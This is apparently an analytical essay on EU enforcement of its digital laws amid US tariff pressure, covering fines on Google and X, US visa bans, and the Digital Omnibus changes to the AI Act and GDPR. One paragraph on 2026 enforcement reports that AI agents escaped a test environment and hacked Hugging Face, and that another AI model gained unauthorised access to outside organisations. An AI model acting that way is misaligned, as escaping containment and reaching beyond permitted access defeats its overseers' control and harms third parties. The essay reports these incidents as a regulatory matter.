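The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion on 5 September, after a four-day delay, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €2.95 billion over abusive practices in online advertising technology* (2025). The case was brought under ordinary competition law, which forbids dominant companies from abusing their position, not under the EU's digital rules.

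Google provides display advertising tools to both publishers and advertisers, and runs AdX, an exchange where they trade through automated auctions. The Commission found that since at least 2014 Google's tool for publishers had favoured AdX, for example by giving it advance information about the best rival bid it had to beat. Google's buying tools also favoured AdX, and one of them mostly avoided competing exchanges. The Commission ordered Google to stop and gave it 60 days to propose a way of ending its conflicts of interest. Its preliminary view was that Google could end them only by selling part of the business.

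Reuters' sources had predicted a "modest" fine. The €2.95 billion fine was about 1% of the 2024 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company. That is well below the 10% that competition law allows, but several times the share that Apple and Meta had paid. The Commission said it had followed its 2006 fining guidelines and taken Google's earlier offences into account. Outsiders cannot check whether the worries about severity changed the figure, but a Commission intent on placating Trump would be unlikely to have chosen so large a fine.

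*European Commission fines Google in ad-tech antitrust case* (Tamsut, 2025) reported that Trump called the fine "discriminatory". The charge was odd because an American federal judge had ruled in April, in a lawsuit brought by the Justice Department and 17 states, that Google had illegally monopolised parts of the same market. The Justice Department had also gone further than Brussels on remedies by asking the court to force the sale of AdX.

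Trump also threatened an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 to "nullify the unfair penalties", according to the Washington Examiner's *EU defends tech rules as Trump threatens retaliation*. Section 301 lets the US trade representative impose tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices.

### The NGO letter and the State of the Union address

The delay split opinion in Europe. Tomaso Duso, chair of Germany's Monopolies Commission, an advisory body, said competition policy must not become "a pawn of the Trump administration". Others thought a fine could reasonably wait a few weeks if whole industries depended on a tariff cut.

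In a letter published by AlgorithmWatch (2025), one of the signatories, 45 organisations and a dozen individuals told von der Leyen on 2 September that her conciliatory approach was not working. They wrote that the EU had "only encouraged the US administration to push for more" by accepting a one-sided trade deal and delaying enforcement. They reminded her of her April remarks about "untouchable" laws and asked her to press ahead with the open investigations and to consider the anti-coercion instrument and limits on American access to critical European technology. The Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, argued the same week that concessions to Trump only lead to new demands.

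Von der Leyen did not answer the letter directly, but her State of the Union address to the European Parliament eight days later dealt with the same criticism. In the *2025 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (von der Leyen, 2025), she said that the EU exports over €500 billion of goods a year to the United States, that millions of jobs depend on this, and that she would "never gamble with people's jobs or livelihoods". She then said of the EU's environmental and digital laws, "We set our own regulations," and added that Europe would always make its own decisions. She then returned to defending the deal and asked her audience to "picture the chaos" of a full trade war.

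She spoke more firmly about regulation than she had in Paris, where she did not answer Vance. But she was defending the right to make rules, which delaying a fine does not violate, and she did not say the EU would apply them regardless of pressure. She did not mention the previous Friday's Google fine or name the DSA and DMA. She called the trade deal the best available and did not adopt Ribera's suggestion that the EU might abandon it.

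In the same speech, von der Leyen said an omnibus on digital rules was on its way, to make business easier. But she also compared social media with smoking and drinking, and promised a panel of experts to advise on whether to keep children off it until a certain age. Such a limit would be a new burden on mostly American platforms, so her interest in simpler rules did not extend to everything Washington disliked.

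The letter's signatories had some evidence for their position, since Trump's August threat followed a deal that had given him much of what he wanted. Von der Leyen's position was supported by the real cost of the 27.5% car tariff, which was already in force. In September, neither side could show how Washington would react to a firmer line.

### The steel offer, the X fine and the visa bans

In late November Howard Lutnick and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met European officials in Brussels for the first time since the July deal. The EU wanted relief from the 50% tariffs on its steel and aluminium. Armangau's *EU must ‘stand by the promises made’ on digital rules* reports that Lutnick wanted the EU to apply its digital laws in a more "balanced" way, but did not ask it to repeal them, and that the United States would "then" deal with steel and aluminium. This was a direct offer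 to exchange tariff relief for softer enforcement, the area where von der Leyen's Commission had the most discretion.

Šefčovič replied that the rules did not discriminate and that the EU was working hard to explain them. Virkkunen, who also met the two Americans, stressed the importance of the DSA and DMA. An unnamed European official told Armangau that steel and digital rules were separate matters. Vestager, who had left office by then, said the laws were "not crazy" and urged the EU to keep its promise to Europeans that online services would be safe.

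Less than two weeks later, on 5 December, the Commission fined X €120 million. It was the first decision to find a company in breach of the DSA, according to the Commission text carried by EU Reporter, and it came two years after the investigation had opened. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, describes three breaches:

- X sold its blue checkmark to anyone who paid, without verifying who they were, which misled users about which accounts to trust.
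- Its public archive of advertisements contained incorrect information and fell short on transparency and access, so researchers could not use it properly to look for scams and false advertising.
- It obstructed researchers who wanted access to the platform's public data.

None of the three charges concerns which opinions people may post. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, was among the officials who accused Europe of targeting American companies, and Virkkunen rejected the suggestion of censorship, according to Tech Digest's *EU fines X €120 million for violating Digital Services Act*. On this decision, her argument was stronger. One could still argue that the Commission chose the safest charges available, since a fine over illegal content or disinformation would have been much easier to attack as censorship.

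It is hard to judge how severe the fine was against the DSA's ceiling of 6% of turnover, because X is a private company and does not publish full accounts. X is far smaller than Apple or Google, so €120 million may well have been a larger share of its revenue than their fines were of theirs. The Commission would not have issued the fine eleven days after hearing Lutnick's bargain if it had wanted to accept it. On 15 December, with Washington still refusing to lower the metal tariffs unless the EU eased its rules, Šefčovič said, "We are going to protect our tech sovereignty," according to Bloomberg's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc’s Tech Rules* (2025). Steel tariffs were still at 50% a year later.

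On 23 December the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor American views. The best known was Thierry Breton, the French commissioner who oversaw the DSA until he left office in 2024. The other four worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. One of them, Imran Ahmed, runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had signed the September letter. The Commission condemned the bans and asked Washington for an explanation.

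Breton no longer had any power over X, so the ban was more likely to affect officials still in office, who could now expect similar treatment. The September letter had mentioned reports that Washington was considering sanctions on the people who enforced the DSA, so the idea was older than the X fine. Still, the bans came after the firmest decision of the autumn, which makes it hard to believe that firmness alone would have reduced the pressure.

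### Enforcement in 2026

On 26 June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a digital services tax or went ahead with plans for one. These were national taxes, which von der Leyen did not control. Trump said the tariff would override existing trade agreements, including the EU deal with its 15% ceiling. TaxProf Blog noted that the threat came shortly after the EU had finalised its own tariff cuts, and said it might be an attempt to reopen an issue the deal had left out.

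On 23 July, her Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA, even though Washington was about to impose new tariffs (Euronews, *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs*, 2026). The fine concerned Google's ranking of search results and its limits on steering customers to other offers, according to Campbell's *Trump threatens EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine* (2026). South China Morning Post's *EU fines Google US$1 billion, risking US fury* (2026) described it as the largest total against one company under the DMA. It was less than 0.3% of Alphabet's annual revenue. The Commission had sent Google its preliminary findings sixteen months earlier.

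The US trade representative said the fine "creates uncertainty" for the trade deal, according to Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (2026). The next day Trump said the EU would pay a "very big price" and again raised the possibility of a Section 301 investigation and new tariffs, Gulf News' *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine* reported. In September 2025 the Commission had postponed a fine because of the prospect of such a reaction. This time it went ahead in the same week that US tariffs were changing, which is the best single piece of evidence for von der Leyen's claim.

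The AI Act was the last of the laws to reach this stage. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's annual sales. Virkkunen explained in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) that companies must now answer the office's requests for information and, where necessary, give it access to their models. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that later in August the office sent questions about safety, security and training to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Because the questions went to companies in all three regions, it is hard to argue that they discriminate against US companies.

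Over the summer, AI agents at OpenAI escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews. "Our AI Office has started enforcing these rules," Virkkunen said in Dublin on 14 October, without naming either company.

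Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The main obstacle may be legal, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act reaches that far. If the Commission decides not to proceed, it can credibly cite the exemption, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether Washington influenced the decision.

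## The Digital Omnibus and the charge of concession

On 19 November 2025, von der Leyen's Commission proposed changes to the AI Act and the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The EU amended the AI Act before August 2026, when the AI Office could begin fining AI companies. Critics said von der Leyen was giving Washington what she had refused it in the trade talks. She had never promised to leave the laws as they were, and there had been signs since February 2025 that they would change.

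### Signs before November

On 11 February 2025, the day Vance spoke in Paris, the Commission published a work programme that included plans to withdraw the AI Liability Directive. It had proposed the directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue over harm from AI. According to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), courts could have ordered a company under the directive to hand over technical documents if a claim was plausible. In some cases, they would also have presumed that the company's fault had led to the damage unless the company proved otherwise.

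Euractiv's headline, *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation* (Datta and Hartmann, 2025), suggested a connection with the speech. The Commission can hardly have made the decision that afternoon, but American criticism of EU tech rules predated the speech. The Commission said it saw "no foreseeable agreement" on the directive. This was credible, because EU governments had shown little interest in it from the start, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. Axel Voss, the German conservative leading Parliament's work on the directive, was unconvinced. He called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" that would benefit "only Big Tech" (Kroet, 2025, *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*). Voss belongs to von der Leyen's own party, the European People's Party (EPP). Verfassungsblog seems right that US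 opposition may have played a part but that the directive's prospects were already poor.

The next warning concerned the code of practice, which sets out how makers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. The first two drafts required companies to assess the risks of large-scale discrimination and election interference. The third, in March, moved such risks to a list for "potential consideration". Lawmakers who had negotiated the Act wrote to Virkkunen that this was "dangerous, undemocratic" and misread the law. Brando Benifei, the first signatory, told Fortune that he thought American pressure had influenced the third draft and that it would be naive to try to satisfy Trump this way, "because it would never be enough". After a meeting with the AI Office, he was hopeful that it would reverse the change.

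In early July, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the Act's main duties for general-purpose models and high-risk systems, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Citizen Digital's *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules* reported that Alphabet, Meta, Mistral and ASML also wanted a delay. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, answered them on 4 July: "There is no grace period. There is no pause." He said the deadlines were in a legal text and the Commission could do very little about them.

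That was true only as long as the Commission did not propose to change the text. In the transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), Regnier himself mentioned a simplification omnibus due later that year. A reporter also pointed out that Virkkunen had just told Politico she would decide the following month whether to stop the clock, depending on the technical standards, and Regnier did not dispute this. Less than five months later, the Commission proposed the delay. His statement held up worst of all the Commission's public statements about the digital laws in 2025, although he was addressing companies and EU governments rather than Washington.

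### What the Commission proposed

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. The omnibus tied them to the readiness of technical standards, which turn the Act's general requirements into specifications. Companies that follow these standards are presumed to comply. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, once the Commission had confirmed that standards and other guidance were available, companies would have six months to comply for stand-alone systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and twelve months for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Even if the standards never came, the rules would apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The delay for stand-alone systems could therefore last up to 16 months.

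The proposal also made several smaller changes to the Act:

- Companies would no longer have to make sure that their staff understand AI. The Commission and member states would encourage training instead.
- A company that considers its system exempt from the high-risk rules, for example because it does only preparatory work, would no longer have to register it in an EU database.
- Companies could use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to check any AI system for bias where this was "necessary". The Act allowed it only for high-risk systems and where "strictly necessary".
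- Generative AI systems already on the market would have until 2 February 2027 to mark their output as artificial in a form that machines can read.
- The AI Office would supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI within the largest online platforms.

The last of these would give Brussels more power over American companies. *What's Driving the EU's AI Act Shake-Up?* (Besliu, 2025) reports that Alexandra Geese, a German Green in the European Parliament, saw advantages in it but warned that the AI Office was not independent of the Commission's wider policy agenda. Her warning had some basis, since trade worries had held up the Google fine only two months earlier.

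A separate proposal would amend the GDPR in three ways that matter for training AI. Companies could use ordinary personal data to develop AI without asking for consent, as long as they put safeguards in place and let anyone opt out, although member states could still require consent. Companies could also leave sensitive data in a training set if it got there by accident and removing it would take disproportionate effort. Finally, the definition of personal data would be narrower. Records with names replaced by codes would no longer necessarily count as personal data for a company that is not reasonably likely to be able to identify the people in them.

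The EU's data protection authorities supported the exception for stray sensitive data, with better safeguards, but objected strongly to the new definition. The Commission said it was following a recent judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. The authorities replied that the proposal went beyond the judgment and "far beyond a technical amendment", as quoted in the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026).

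### Which duties moved

The table compares the original dates in the AI Act with those in the proposal and the final law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists these dates.

| Duty | Original date | Proposal of November 2025 | Final law of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices | 2 February 2025 | No change | No change |
| Duties of makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change | No change |
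| Fines for makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | No change | No change |
| Marking AI output (systems already on the market) | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk rules, stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules, AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
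| Ban on "nudification" apps | None | None | 2 December 2026 |

The Digital Omnibus left the start date for the duties on general-purpose models unchanged. These are the AI Act rules that most directly bind OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and the European chief executives had asked for a pause on them too. Delaying them would have been the obvious choice if von der Leyen had wanted to please Washington with a single change to the Act.

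The omnibus also left out the DSA and the DMA, the laws that Washington complained about most. The full titles of the two proposals, which Morrison Foerster cites, list nine other EU laws to amend and four to repeal.

The charge of concession fits the GDPR changes better. Vance had attacked that law by name in Paris, and looser rules on AI training would most benefit the companies with the most user data, which in Europe are mainly American. The Jacques Delors Centre also argued that big tech companies, with their larger legal departments, are best placed to exploit any uncertainty in the new wording.

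### American pressure and European demand

The most direct evidence of American influence came twelve days before the proposal, when an unnamed senior EU official told the Financial Times that Brussels had been "engaging" with Washington over changes to its digital laws, including the AI Act, while it worked on simplification (*EU set to water down landmark AI Act*, reprinted in The Irish Times, 2025).

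"Engaging" could mean anything from keeping the Americans informed to bargaining with them over the text, and the Commission's replies did not settle which. Regnier said the same day that it was not for a third country to decide, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (2025), and a spokesperson told reporters the following week, "The US will not decide on our simplification agenda." Both statements are about who takes the decision, and neither is a denial that the two sides had discussed it. Even harmless talks would fit poorly with von der Leyen's statement in June that the EU's decision-making was "absolutely untouchable".

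The timing also looked bad. The Commission proposed the omnibus three months after the Joint Statement, and five days later American officials were in Brussels asking for softer enforcement in return for relief on steel, as Tidey reported. Thierry Breton, the former commissioner, said that "no one is fooled over the transatlantic origin of these attempts", and the Greens accused the Commission of seeming to "cave" to Trump and big tech, according to Agence Europe's *‘omnibus’ simplification package marks start of long battle over EU’s digital framework*. If the omnibus was meant as a concession, however, it achieved very little, since Washington kept the steel tariffs and continued to ask for softer enforcement.

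The European causes are older and better documented. In 2023 von der Leyen asked Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, for a report on Europe's competitiveness. The report, delivered in September 2024, made 383 recommendations and blamed slow growth partly on Europe's slow uptake of digital technology, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. On 8 November 2024, EU leaders meeting in Budapest called for a "simplification revolution". Trump had won the US election three days earlier but had not yet taken office. The Commission later proposed ten omnibuses, including the digital package. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists others on farming, chemicals, defence and cars.

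In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's two main standards bodies to write standards for the AI Act by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard under the Act appeared only in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research. Without a delay, companies would have had to comply with the high-risk rules in August 2026 with none of the standards in place, a problem any Commission would have faced whoever was US president.

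Several governments also wanted a delay. Germany and Denmark asked for an extra year, and France came to share the German position. Denmark, which held the Council presidency, wanted a much larger overhaul, while Germany warned against changing the Act's basic structure. Besliu reported that the Dutch government preferred clearer guidance to later deadlines. Laura Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology made a stronger objection, arguing that the late standards were "both foreseeable and avoidable" and that a delay would leave people unprotected in the meantime. She was probably right on both counts, but her criticism concerns how the Commission prepared for the Act and does not suggest that Washington was behind the delay.

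The postponement of the high-risk rules would very likely have happened without Trump. The GDPR changes are harder to explain by European demand alone, since Slovenia, Estonia and Austria had said that the law needed no further amendment. Germany did want changes, and pushed for one of those proposed, a limit on abusive requests by people to see their data. The Jacques Delors Centre cites a study by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, which found that the proposals closely matched the positions of big tech companies. This suggests that the companies had some influence, but European business groups welcomed many of the same changes. If American pressure did shape the GDPR proposal, it more plausibly came from company lobbying than from the US government's tariff threats.

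### Simplification and deregulation

Von der Leyen presented the programme as a response to business, saying that in her meetings with companies simplification was "always their top request". She promised "less paperwork, less overlaps, less complex rules" in *Opening keynote speech by President von der Leyen* (2025), delivered at a September conference on the first anniversary of the Draghi report. In a speech in Italy she said that bureaucracy should be eased by "simplifying" and "not by tearing down our legislation", according to a Euractiv report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. When journalists asked whether the Commission used "simplification" and "deregulation" interchangeably, a Commission spokesperson replied that she was not "an expert in the English language". By 19 November the Commission was distinguishing between the two terms, with an official saying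 that "Simplification is not deregulation", as quoted in IENE's *EU to Delay 'High Risk' AI Rules Until 2027* (2025).

CEPA suggested that von der Leyen avoids the second word because she does not want to seem inconsistent after spending her first term expanding tech regulation, or to appear to give in to Trump.

The distinction between simplifying rules and weakening them is real, but the omnibus does both. Creating a single place to report cybersecurity incidents, which companies had to report under several laws, is simplification. Narrowing the definition of personal data reduces what the law protects, so the Commission's claim in *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) that it was simplifying the GDPR "without lowering data protection standards" is the hardest to accept. The delay to the high-risk rules neither simplifies nor weakens the requirements, which remain exactly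 as complicated as before, as Morrison Foerster pointed out from industry's side.

The privacy group noyb called the package the biggest attack on privacy rights in years. More than 120 organisations had already asked the Commission to halt it, based on a leaked draft. In Parliament the Social Democrats, who usually support von der Leyen, said the text would "recklessly undermine" the EU's digital laws. Geese argued that the draft would give "dominant US firms a freer hand" and make Europe more dependent on them. If that is true, the draft would defeat the purpose of a competitiveness programme.

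The Commission's evidence for the package was thin. It did not carry out a full impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical, and it estimated savings of up to €5 billion by 2029 without estimating costs. The Jacques Delors Centre singled out the end of the registration duty, which the Commission expected to save companies €100 each, or €148,500 a year in total. That saving is very small compared with the loss of a record of which companies had declared themselves exempt.

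The EPP welcomed the package and hoped for quick adoption. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association, called the delays "necessary" and said they would allow time to finish the standards. CCIA Europe, which represents companies such as Google and Amazon, wanted a more ambitious review, and a German electronics association had complained that the leaked draft ignored the Act's "core structural problems". The disappointment of these last two groups counts against the more dramatic descriptions of the AI proposal, which left most of the Act in place.

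### The law of July 2026

Parliament and the member states separated the AI proposal from the rest of the omnibus and hurried to pass it, because without a new law the high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August 2026. Their negotiators agreed on a text on 7 May after nine hours of talks, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)), the same day it approved the tariff cuts for American goods. The member states approved it on 29 June, and the law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

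The delay remained, but in a simpler form. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those in products, whether or not the standards are ready. Companies can now plan for fixed dates, but only one standard had been published by October 2026, so the same argument for a delay could easily be made again next year.

On several other points the final law is stricter than the Commission's proposal. Parliament and the member states restored the registration duty and the "strictly necessary" test for sensitive data, according to iason's *EU Council and Parliament Agree to Simplify and Streamline Artificial Intelligence Rules*. They also made the deadline for marking AI output two months earlier. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that companies must still take steps to support their staff's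 understanding of AI, though they no longer have to ensure it. The AI Office gained its new powers, with exceptions for areas such as policing and banking. Industry also won an exemption for machinery that was not in the proposal. The Commission will instead write AI safety requirements into the existing machinery law.

The most visible addition was a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, including "nudification" apps. Critics had called the law a surrender to American tech companies, but this ban was prompted by a scandal over one of their products, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's negotiators, called the ban on nudification apps a key part of Parliament's mandate, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Von der Leyen can take limited credit for the ban, since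 it was not in her Commission's proposal, but she welcomed the result as "strengthening protections for our citizens", 150sec reported.

Some of the Act's critics thought the Omnibus had achieved little beyond giving Brussels more time. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

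The GDPR changes have moved much more slowly and were not yet law when the AI amendments took effect in July 2026. In March, negotiations had not begun, and Parliament was still arguing over who should handle the file. The Commission is also reviewing the cumulative effect of its digital laws in a "digital fitness check", which it plans to complete in the first quarter of 2027. The review covers the whole digital rulebook, so it could lead to changes in the DSA and the DMA, which the omnibus did not change.
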